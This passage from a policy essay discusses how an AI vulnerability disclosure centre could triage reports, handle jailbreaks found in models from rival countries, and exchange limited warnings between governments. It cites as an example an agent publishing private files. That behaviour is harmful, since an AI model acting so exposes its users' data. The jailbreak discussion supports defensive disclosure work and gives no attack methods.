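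Other reports, such as a claim that an agent published private files last month, can't be checked this way. For those, the centre could limit how many unconfirmed reports a new finder may have open at once, and raise the limit as her reports prove accurate. It should exempt emergencies, or the limit will eventually delay an urgent report. It should also publish its current waiting time, so that a finder who faces a six-week wait can warn the developer herself.

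### Findings that cross to a rival

Even allies hesitate to report flaws to each other's governments. A person close to CVE told CSO Online that some Europeans don't want to send technical data directly to something the US government funds. There has reportedly been talk of amending the EU's Cyber Resilience Act to refer to ENISA's vulnerability identifiers instead of CVE's. Distrust will be much greater between the United States and China, although companies in each country use models from the other.

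Suppose the centre learns of a jailbreak in a Chinese model that American companies host. It could give the hosts a filter first, but it would need the Chinese developer to train a safer version. If China's 48-hour rule covers jailbreaks, anything the centre tells the developer may also reach the Chinese government.

How much that matters depends on what the jailbreak produces. A government with its own weapons laboratories probably gains little from a chatbot's advice on making a weapon, while a terrorist group might gain a lot, so both countries have good reason to want that jailbreak fixed. A jailbreak that helps people break into computer networks is more useful to a state's hackers, so the centre should describe only the general weakness until other developers have repaired their models.

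Under the same Chinese rule, a researcher in Shanghai who found a flaw in an American model could tell the developer but probably not the centre. The centre's contracts could require developers to pass such reports on to it.

Rival governments have agreed to exchange limited warnings before. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, without having to explain how their weapons worked. National contacts for AI could similarly share a model's name, the kind of danger and the planned publication date, but not the prompt.

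The recipient would have trouble verifying such a notice, and a government could send a false one to make a rival withdraw a successful product. To show that the notice is genuine, the sender could demonstrate the jailbreak on a harmless test topic while officials from the other country watch the results.
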